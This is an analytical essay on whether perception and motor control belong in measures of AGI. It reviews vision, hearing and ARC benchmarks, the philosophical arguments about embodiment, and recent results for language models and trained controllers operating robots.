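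In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested people and 25 models on what people can work out from a scene at a glance. They rejected questions that need only sharp sight, meaning those that become obvious when part of the picture is enlarged. One of the 522 remaining questions asks whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People scored 93.1%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so it could not have got most of its correct answers by guessing from the wording.

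Guo and colleagues also classified 8,573 wrong answers by cause:

- **Perception (53%).** The model misjudged something visible, such as a size or the direction a person was facing, or missed the decisive clue.
- **Latent inference (41%).** The model failed to work out something that was not visible, such as a person's motive or how many objects an obstacle was hiding.
- **Reasoning (5%).** The model had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion.

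The figure for reasoning is so low partly because the category is narrow. It excludes latent inference, such as working out what is behind an obstacle, which most people would call reasoning. If latent inference is included, reasoning's share of failures rises to 46%, almost equal to perception's.

*BabyVision* (2026) compared models with children. Its 388 questions test basic skills, such as following a line through a tangle, that children aged 3 to 12 can manage with little or no language. In January 2026 The Decoder reported that only Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher than toddlers, and that it was still well behind six-year-olds. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Newer models have replaced all three, so these scores show where models stood at the start of the year. Even the best model counted the blocks in a three-dimensional stack correctly only 20.5% of the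 time, and counting was still a weak point in the tests published in November.

The table shows why the headline scores of the three later tests are not directly comparable.

| Test | How a model passes a question | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Right on a single try | 90.8%, original questions only | 97.8% |
| *HumanSightBench* | Right on at least one of three tries | 100%, by design | 65.6% |
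| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | Every required point in the answer is right | 93.1% | 53.6% |

### Hearing beyond transcription

These tests all concern sight. There is less evidence on hearing. Models have done best at transcribing speech, which is also the easiest part of hearing to test. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for speech recognition but none for separating speech sounds, keeping a rhythm or judging music.

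Two benchmarks from the same year showed similar weaknesses. MMAU-Pro has over 5,000 questions about speech, music, other sounds and mixtures of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.2% on it, and models did little better than chance in several categories. STAR-Bench tests whether models can judge the pitch, loudness and length of sounds, where they come from, and the order in which events happened. Both benchmarks are over a year old, so their results are weak evidence of how well the newest models hear.

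STAR-Bench replaced audio recordings with written captions and asked models the same questions. On earlier hearing benchmarks, this had lowered accuracy only slightly, which suggests that those benchmarks tested understanding of things that are easy to put into words more than they tested hearing. On STAR-Bench, accuracy fell sharply, because a caption such as "a car passes" leaves out how quickly the car passed and on which side.

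Sminchisescu (2026) argues in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* that models still lack a general way to match sounds to their sources. In a busy kitchen, for example, a listener has to work out which person spoke and which pan hissed, even if one is out of sight. Existing methods can do this in particular settings. The paper states a position and does not measure how often current models fail.

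### One score for two abilities

If a test shows a puzzle as an image, the solver has to read the image correctly and then reason correctly about it. Suppose that a misread image always leads to a wrong answer. The chance of solving the puzzle is then

P(solved) = v × r

A model's score on visual puzzles is v × r, where v is the chance that it reads the image correctly and r is the chance that it then reasons correctly. If a model solves 40% of the puzzles, you can't tell from the score alone whether it read 50% of them correctly and reasoned well (0.5 × 0.8) or read 80% correctly and reasoned badly (0.8 × 0.5).

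Small errors in reading add up quickly in ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. A small puzzle might have three pairs of example grids and one test grid, each five squares by five, for a total of 175 squares. A model that reads each square correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would read the whole puzzle correctly only 17% of the time (0.99¹⁷⁵). Real models do not read grids one square at a time, and a solver can sometimes recover from a misread square, but a model that reads nearly every square correctly could still fail most of the puzzles.

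In the invented example below, the rule is to reflect the grid from left to right. The numbers stand for colours, and 0 is an empty square. A model has worked out the rule from the examples, but it sees the coloured square in the bottom row one place too far to the left.

| Row | Test grid | Correct answer | Grid as the model reads it | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 2 0 0 | 0 0 2 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 0 0 2 0 |
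| Middle | 2 2 0 0 | 0 0 2 2 | 2 2 0 0 | 0 0 2 2 |
| Bottom | 0 0 0 3 | 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 0 | 0 3 0 0 |

The model applies the rule correctly and gets ten of the twelve squares right. But an ARC answer has to be right in every square, so the model scores zero, the same as one that failed to find the rule. If it had received the grid as numbers, it would probably have got full marks.

IQ tests have the same problem. In 2024 Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues at Google gave models parts of the Wechsler test for adults. On verbal comprehension, the models scored as well as or better than 98% of people. On perceptual reasoning, which includes matrix puzzles and fitting shapes together, the models that could process images scored between the 0.1st and the 10th percentile. A psychologist would conclude that a person with these scores and normal eyesight had trouble reasoning about shapes, but a model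 might get the same scores only because it could not see the shapes properly. These models are long out of date, but a low perceptual reasoning score would be ambiguous in the same way for any model.

### Separating seeing from reasoning

One way to separate perception from reasoning is to give models the same puzzle as an image and as text. In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this with 48 very simple ARC-style puzzles. GPT-4 solved about two thirds when given the grids as rows of numbers, but the version that accepted images solved only about a quarter when given pictures. People solved 95%.

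In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and others also asked newer models to state the rule they had found. The models' answers were much less accurate with images than with text, but many of the rules they stated for the images were correct. In those cases they had found the rule but failed to apply it, as in the grid example. With text, models sometimes reached the right answer by a rule that relied on a superficial feature of the numbers, so a text score can overstate how well a model reasons.

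Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, split the task into two stages. In the first stage, a model describes each image in words without seeing any of the others, so that it cannot look for the rule while it is describing. In the second, a model receives the descriptions along with the original puzzle and solves it. The researchers tried this on three sets of puzzles:

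- **Mini-ARC** is a set of small ARC puzzles. GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20%.
- **Bongard-LOGO** shows two groups of line drawings and asks which group a new drawing belongs to. GPT-4o's score rose from 62% to 73%, where guessing would give 50%.
- **ACRE** shows which objects make a board light up and asks what other combinations would do. The score of LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, rose from 22% to 34.5%.

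They then had GPT-4o describe the ACRE images and LLaVA-1.5 do the reasoning. This pair scored 82.5%, while GPT-4o scored 93% on its own. Better descriptions therefore closed about 85% of the gap between the weak model and the strong one. ACRE favours their case, though, because its rules are fairly simple once the objects are identified.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found that about 80% of the failures began with a perception error. They attributed each failure to its earliest mistake, which may overstate the role of perception, because a model that misread the examples might have failed to find the rule even if it had read them correctly.

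The Mini-ARC results show how much this matters. Wang and colleagues examined 50 puzzles under each method.

| Result on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 6 | 13 |
| Failed through misreading an example | 38 | 22 |
| Failed through misreading the test grid | 1 | 2 |
| Failed to find the rule | 4 | 9 |
| Failed to apply the rule | 1 | 4 |

The descriptions reduced perception errors by 15, but the model solved only 7 more puzzles because the other 8 errors became reasoning errors. Perception errors had therefore masked a good deal of weak reasoning as well as good reasoning. The table also shows that failures like the one in the grid example, where the model misreads only the test grid, were rare. Most of the misreading happened earlier, in the examples, and kept the model from finding the right rule.

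GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are old models, and newer ones do far better on ARC puzzles, so these percentages no longer describe the best AI. The study by Guo and colleagues is better evidence about current models. It used a very different kind of question, but it also traced about half of the failures to perception.

### Is describing the puzzle part of solving it?

Wang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to better perception, because describing the images one at a time reveals nothing about the rule. But the improvement could have two other causes. Writing the descriptions gives the model more computation before it answers, which often improves answers on its own. The researchers also told the model what to describe, such as objects, colours and shapes, because people notice these automatically, and those instructions may have helped.

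The second explanation is the more serious objection. A grid with nine green squares in a block can be described as nine green squares or as one green object. If the rule is that the object rotates, a solver who thinks of it as one object has already solved much of the puzzle. In 2023 Yudong Xu and colleagues tested this effect using only text. GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 easy ARC puzzles when it received the grids as text, and nearly twice as many when another program first converted the grids into lists of objects. GPT-4 had all the information both times, so the improvement did not come from seeing the grids better.

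David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made a more general version of this objection in 1992. They criticised a program called BACON, which had supposedly rediscovered Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. BACON's designers had given it a table containing only those two quantities, whereas Kepler had spent years working out which quantities mattered. Chalmers and his colleagues argued that building a suitable representation of a problem is a central part of intelligence, and that a program given one ready-made has skipped it. This is compatible with Chalmers's later view that thought does not require senses, because a system that receives only text also has to decide how to represent a problem.

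In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated each puzzle as a task of turning one image into another, and trained a standard vision model on ARC data alone. The model solved 60.4% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC, close to the average for people. This supports the view that ARC largely tests vision. It also supports Chalmers and colleagues, because the researchers chose how to represent the puzzles and that choice made a large difference.

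The objection does not apply equally to every text version. A simple program can convert a grid into rows of numbers without judging what matters, but describing the grid as a green object in one corner and a key in another requires that judgement. A test could therefore present each puzzle as an image, as rows of numbers and as a list of objects. If a model does better with the numbers than with the image, the difference is mostly due to how well it sees. If it does better still with the list of objects, the further difference is mostly due to how well it chooses a representation, which is arguably part of reasoning.

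Rows of numbers suit models better than people. Wang and colleagues point out that an ARC puzzle becomes much harder for a person when it is typed out, since the shapes are no longer easy to see. Letting the model read numbers while the person looks at colours is a fair way to compare their reasoning, because each gets the form that suits it, but it does not show that the model could solve the puzzle from the picture.

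Researchers need to measure perception separately whether or not they include it in their definition of AGI. Otherwise, a model's trouble with pictures could lower its reasoning score by an unknown amount, and if the definition includes perception, the same misread picture could lower its scores for both vision and reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing matrix puzzles in words as well as in pictures, but they count both results towards reasoning.

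## Is controlling a body part of intelligence?

Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skill and touch out of the AGI Score because they want to measure a mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors. A robot with a weak gripper may drop a cup despite having a good plan, just as a model that misreads a puzzle may fail it despite reasoning well. A person who breaks an arm doesn't become less intelligent, nor does a robot become more intelligent when it gets a stronger motor. But this reasoning justifies leaving out all of motor ability only if motor ability depends entirely on arms and motors.

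### Control and strength

Hernández-Orallo separates how well a system controls its actuators from how strong they are. If two robots have identical hands and sensors, and one picks up an egg while the other crushes it, the difference must come from how each uses what it senses to adjust its grip. Adjusting a grip takes constant prediction and correction, which seems at least as cognitive as telling which of two notes is higher, a skill the AGI Score counts.

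People can keep this control after they lose the use of their muscles, and can use it to direct a machine instead. In 2012 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues described a woman who had been unable to move her limbs since a stroke nearly 15 years earlier. Using an implant that recorded signals from her motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, she steered a robotic arm to a bottle of coffee and drank from it.

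Robots make the comparison easier because different models can operate the same kind of machine. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports results on a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF. Models control a real two-armed robot and attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The improvement came with a new model, so better motors are unlikely to explain it.

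Not all control involves thought, though. A cat with a severed spinal cord can learn to step on a moving treadmill with its hind legs, even though they get no instructions from the brain. Moving the fingers separately does depend on the brain, and damage to the motor cortex can leave a person able to close a hand but unable to do this. Anyone who included motor control in a definition would have to specify which levels of it count.

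### What the AGI Score already counts

The AGI Score is also inconsistent about leaving out actuators. It gives points for a natural voice, quick reactions and moving a pointer. Its rhythm test includes playing or humming along with a beat, which requires the system to time its output to a sound. A system's results on these items depend partly on its speech synthesiser, processors and network connection. The score also covers planning movements, with a question about how to zip up a suitcase.

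Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a system can do all of this without a body. That is true, but it is a reason to exclude physical hardware, whereas the reason they give excludes anything that isn't part of the mind. A simulated robot hand needs no more physical hardware than a virtual mouse, so the AGI Score could include a test of simulated motor control as easily as it includes pointer fluency.

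A better argument for leaving motor skill out is that it is hard to measure fairly. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), a study from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave language models control of several robots in four ways. The models could choose each low-level command, write a program to control the robot, train a controller by trial and error, or give instructions to an already trained controller. They found that a model's results depended as much on the robot and the method of control as on the model itself.

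An AGI Score with a motor domain could therefore change a good deal if the tester switched robots. Test designers could reduce this problem by specifying one robot and one method of control, but they would still have to choose which, and a human-shaped robot might suit people better than it suits machines.

### Hawking, a brain in a vat and an alien on the radio

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, argue that today's large language models are already AGI. Two of the four authors work in philosophy, and the others in linguistics and computer science. One of the objections they consider is that the models have no bodies. The philosophy blog Daily Nous quotes their answer in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

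Chen and colleagues conclude that motor abilities are "separable from general intelligence", and they give three examples. People would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated by radio, and they would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Chen and colleagues also conclude that people who demand a body from AI show a bias towards humans.

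They also reject the idea that a general intelligence must be able to do everything. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, one of their examples is that people lack an octopus's ability to control its eight arms independently. This shows that general intelligence does not require every ability. But nobody proposes requiring the octopus's ability, and motor control is different because nearly all people have it.

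The three examples support different conclusions:

- **Hawking.** He was already a graduate student when he developed motor neurone disease, and he lost movement gradually over the following decades. His case is good evidence that an intelligent person does not need working limbs, but not that a child can learn to think without them.
- **The brain in a vat.** The brain has no muscles, but its motor cortex could be intact. If somebody connected it to a robotic arm, it might be able to use the arm as Hochberg's patient did. The example therefore separates intelligence from actuators, but not from the ability to control them.
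- **The alien.** A conversation by radio would not reveal whether the alien could control a body if it had one. To separate intelligence from motor control, we have to imagine an alien that could not. It still seems possible for it to be intelligent, but whether it would match people across the range of cognitive abilities depends on whether motor control is one of them.

Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In a comment on the blog post, the philosopher Daniel Story argues that because this definition compares AGI with humans, they cannot dismiss a human ability as an anthropocentric requirement. The alien might be intelligent but would not have AGI by their definition, because it would lack motor control.

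Story is right that the definition has a built-in bias towards humans, but Chen and colleagues could reply in two ways. Their definition requires only "almost all" cognitive tasks, so it might allow a system to fail the ones that involve movement. They could also deny that motor control is a cognitive task, which would make the definition and the examples consistent. They would need an argument for this, and the three examples don't contain one.

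### Feedback instead of a body

Another commenter, Will Conner, who says he is not an expert, objects that the *Nature* commentary conflates intelligence with general intelligence. We might well call the radio alien intelligent before deciding how general its intelligence is. Conner also thinks the charge of anthropocentrism is unfair, since people who think intelligence needs a body don't say it has to be a human body, and many of them readily call some molluscs intelligent.

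He mainly argues that bodies matter because they provide feedback. On this view, a general intelligence has to notice the results of its actions and adapt to them, and a body is one way to get that feedback. Hawking could do this with a wheelchair and a speech synthesiser. This is a better explanation of why a body might matter than the idea that flesh or metal is special. It also weakens the case for requiring motor ability, because a model can get feedback without a body.

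Berman and colleagues provide some evidence that adapting to feedback matters in robotics. They tested models on simple control problems, including a pinball game they invented so that no model could have seen it in training. On the pinball game and on balancing a pendulum, most newer models did about as well as older ones on the first attempt but improved much more on later attempts, after seeing what had happened. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception because many of its first attempts at the pendulum were already good.

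The AGI Score includes a little of this. One of its reasoning skills, adaptation, requires a system to work out an unstated sorting rule from being told whether each answer is right. But the system has time to think before each answer, while a robot that has started to fall must react immediately, so learning a sorting rule is weak evidence that a system could keep a robot upright.

### Moravec's paradox

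In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. It seems paradoxical because people find perception and movement easier. Almost every healthy child learns to pick up a toy, but few adults learn to play chess well.

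Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them very good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are still bad at it and notice the effort. On this account, picking up a toy seems easy only because the brain does the hard part unconsciously.

Another possible explanation is the lack of training data. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics and very little about how hard to squeeze a sponge. Developers can also check millions of answers to mathematical problems at little expense, whereas a real robot takes time to attempt each task and may break something. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions. If data is the main problem, robots should improve quickly once developers collect enough of it or find good simulations.

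Difficulty alone does not make movement part of intelligence. Moravec's paradox shows that a task can require a great deal of computation even though people find it easy, and people sometimes use it to argue that leaving movement out of AGI leaves out the hardest part of intelligence. But the immune system also solves very hard problems, such as recognising microbes the body has never encountered, and hardly anyone includes it in a definition of intelligence. Including movement requires another reason, such as that it depends on learning, prediction and choice.

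### Is language a sufficient test?

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. He liked this arrangement partly because it separated a person's physical abilities from their intellectual ones. According to Johnson, researchers at the University of California, San Diego found in March 2025 that people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time in such a test.

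In *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins argue that Turing was wrong to treat language without a body as a sufficient test of intelligence. They accept that language models have passed Turing's test by many measures and can write a sonnet on request, a task from his 1950 paper. But they believe the models aren't truly intelligent and compare them to very sophisticated calculators for words.

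The title recalls Rodney Brooks's 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, which argued that AI researchers should build machines that sense and act before trying to give them abstract reasoning. An elephant can find water and cooperate with other elephants without writing anything, so intelligence does not require the ability to write sonnets. If Tellex and Watkins are right about language models, a system can also write sonnets without being intelligent.

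Even so, a conversation can be an insufficient test of AGI for reasons unrelated to physical ability. For example, a short conversation doesn't test whether a system will remember anything the next day, but a second conversation could. Physical skill, like language, is not sufficient for AGI, since an elephant has excellent control of its trunk but would not meet any definition discussed here.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a deeper problem for Turing's test in the comments on Daily Nous. In principle, an enormous table could list a good reply to every possible conversation. A program that looked up its replies in the table would pass the test without being intelligent. Giving the program a robot body would not remove this problem, because a still larger table could list a movement for every possible sequence of camera images. Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour alone,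 whatever the behaviour.

### General-purpose models controlling robots

Brooks remains sceptical about using language models in robots. In a passage reposted on a forum under the title *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, he says that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". Recent results are hard to reconcile with a claim this strong, at least if it covers language models later extended to accept images.

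Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests general-purpose models on ten tasks, using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model gets five practice attempts and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts in scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43, and a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in 41. Artificial Analysis also gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra's score at 71.0 out of 100.

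Success rates differed widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded in playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model also walked the robot to its goal every time. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore succeeded in all 40 attempts at these four tasks, but in only 21 of its 60 attempts at the others. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack in total.

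This looks like a modern case of Moravec's paradox, since a young child can put a sock in a washing machine but may not be able to add on an abacus. But the division isn't simply between thinking and moving, since fitting a part onto a cart also takes precise movement. Cloth and dishes may be harder because a hand can easily bend the cloth or hide the dish from the camera.

The perfect walking results more likely came from a ready-made walking controller than from the models' own ability to balance the robot. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues tested models on the same kind of humanoid, and none could get it to stand up after a fall. They concluded that the models of the time could not control a humanoid without a pretrained controller. It would be surprising if, four months later, every model had learned to balance it perfectly but still could not load a dishwasher. If a ready-made controller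 handled the walking, the models were choosing where to go, much as a person does while the spinal cord helps with the rhythm of the steps.

Direct control of an arm is more informative about general models because an arm fixed in place does not have to balance. When Berman and colleagues had models choose each movement of a simulated arm in a kitchen, the success rate was between 0 and 5.5%. The newer models were better at reaching and grasping objects but usually made a mistake before the end of the task.

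GPT-6 Astra came out two months later. Williams reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that Astra could specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to other software. Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robotics. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general-purpose models first and second on the company's own index in November, ahead of every system designed only to control robots.

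If a model can outperform specialised controllers, some of what robot tests measure is probably general ability, such as understanding a scene and revising a failed plan. The human studies similarly found that people's joystick skills are related to their general cognitive ability. But OpenAI may also have trained its models on robot data, and the rankings do not show how much of the improvement came from general training.

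### Does a slow controller count?

General-purpose models are still slow. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models they tested could give only 0.2 to 0.4. They therefore paused the simulation while a model generated each command, so the robot could not fall over in the meantime.

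Whether it is fair to pause the simulation while the model decides what to do depends on what one wants to measure. A faster computer could run the same model more quickly without changing any of its decisions, which is a good reason to pause if one wants to separate the mind from its hardware. But a juggler who knows where every ball will land still cannot juggle if he reaches for it two seconds late, because doing the right thing in time is a large part of motor skill.

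Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a separate domain, so they would have difficulty arguing that timing belongs only to the hardware. They could separate timing from control by testing a model twice, once with pauses and once without. The first test would show whether it chose good movements, and the second whether it chose them quickly enough to be useful.

### A trained controller in a car factory

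Roboticists can also train a model specifically to control robots, such as a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Williams explains that Google made an early one, RT-2, in 2023 by taking a language model that could process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2's largest version could send the robot only one to three commands a second.

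Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a recent model that the company says can control any type of robot, from a tabletop arm to a humanoid. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, the model controlled a humanoid made by Apptronik on production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

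宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* ("Google launches its strongest robot model") that one model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the whole job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved performance and that it fell only slightly in the move to the real production line.

Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, which makes the 96% hard to assess. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. The meaning of the 96% also depends on what counts as one success. If a success is placing a single bracket, and mistakes are independent, the robot would get ten brackets in a row right only about two thirds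 of the time (0.96¹⁰).

The result shows that a trained controller can be reliable at a particular job in a real factory, but it is much weaker evidence of general motor ability. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) ("Google unveils its strongest robot VLA") reports that, on other tasks, the model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took down a hanging mug and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. An earlier model had never succeeded with the toolbox or the dustpan.

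Some of the credit for a machine's performance may also belong to the people who prepared it. Hernández-Orallo remarks that when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the research team really won, with the help of a powerful computer. The same concern applies to a robot that engineers have prepared for one production line. It applies less to a model that writes its own control program after five practice attempts, because the model does more of the preparation itself.

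| Test | Robot | What chooses the movements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues, direct control | Simulated arm | A general-purpose model | 0 to 5.5% |
| XDOF | Real two-armed robot | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% |
| Artificial Analysis | Simulated humanoid | GPT-6.2 Astra and code it writes, probably with a ready-made walking controller | 61% |
| Mercedes-Benz trial | Real humanoid | Gemini Robotics 2.5, while another model tracks the job | 96% |

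The percentages do not show which system is better, because the tasks are so different. GPT-6.2 Astra was not tested on sorting brackets in the factory, nor Gemini Robotics 2.5 on the laundry in Artificial Analysis' simulation.

The two approaches can also work together. When Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a vision-language-action model, the pair generally did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. The best supervisors came close to its results and helped on tasks it could not do by itself. With any such pair, it is again unclear which model should get the points for motor ability.

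### Forecasts with and without a robot

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive, and only one of them includes robotics. That question requires a system that can assemble a detailed model car from instructions when given suitable actuators. This wording separates control from hardware, because the system must be able to control the actuators but doesn't have to come with them.

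| | Question about "weakly general" AI | Question about "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition | A two-hour Turing test with expert judges who can send text, images and sound |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Working out what pronouns refer to; school mathematics from pictures of the exam pages | At least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average |
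| Other software tasks | Learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from its images | Solving 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Robotics | None | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari |

In 2025, forecasters typically expected the second set of conditions to be met several years after the first. Besides robotics, the second set has a longer and harder conversation test, a broader test of knowledge and a programming test, so the gap can't be attributed to robotics alone.

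Both questions require one system to meet every condition, so the date depends on whichever condition takes longest:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, T_robot)

Here T is the date on which a system meets all the conditions, T₁, T₂ and so on are the dates for the conditions that do not involve a robot, and T_robot is the date for the model car. Suppose a system meets the last of the other conditions in 2028. If the model car takes until 2030, the robotics condition delays T by two years. If the car still takes until 2030 but the conversation test takes until 2031, the robotics condition adds no delay.

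The forecasts may also partly reflect when somebody will run the tests. The Loebner Prize has not been held since 2019, and a company with a capable system might see no reason to have it build a model Ferrari. Metaculus could measure how much the robotics condition matters by asking the same forecasters about the second set of conditions with and without the model car, but the difference would show only how long they expect motor skill to take. Both existing questions require perception, since even the supposedly weaker one requires a system to read exam pages and play a video game by sight.
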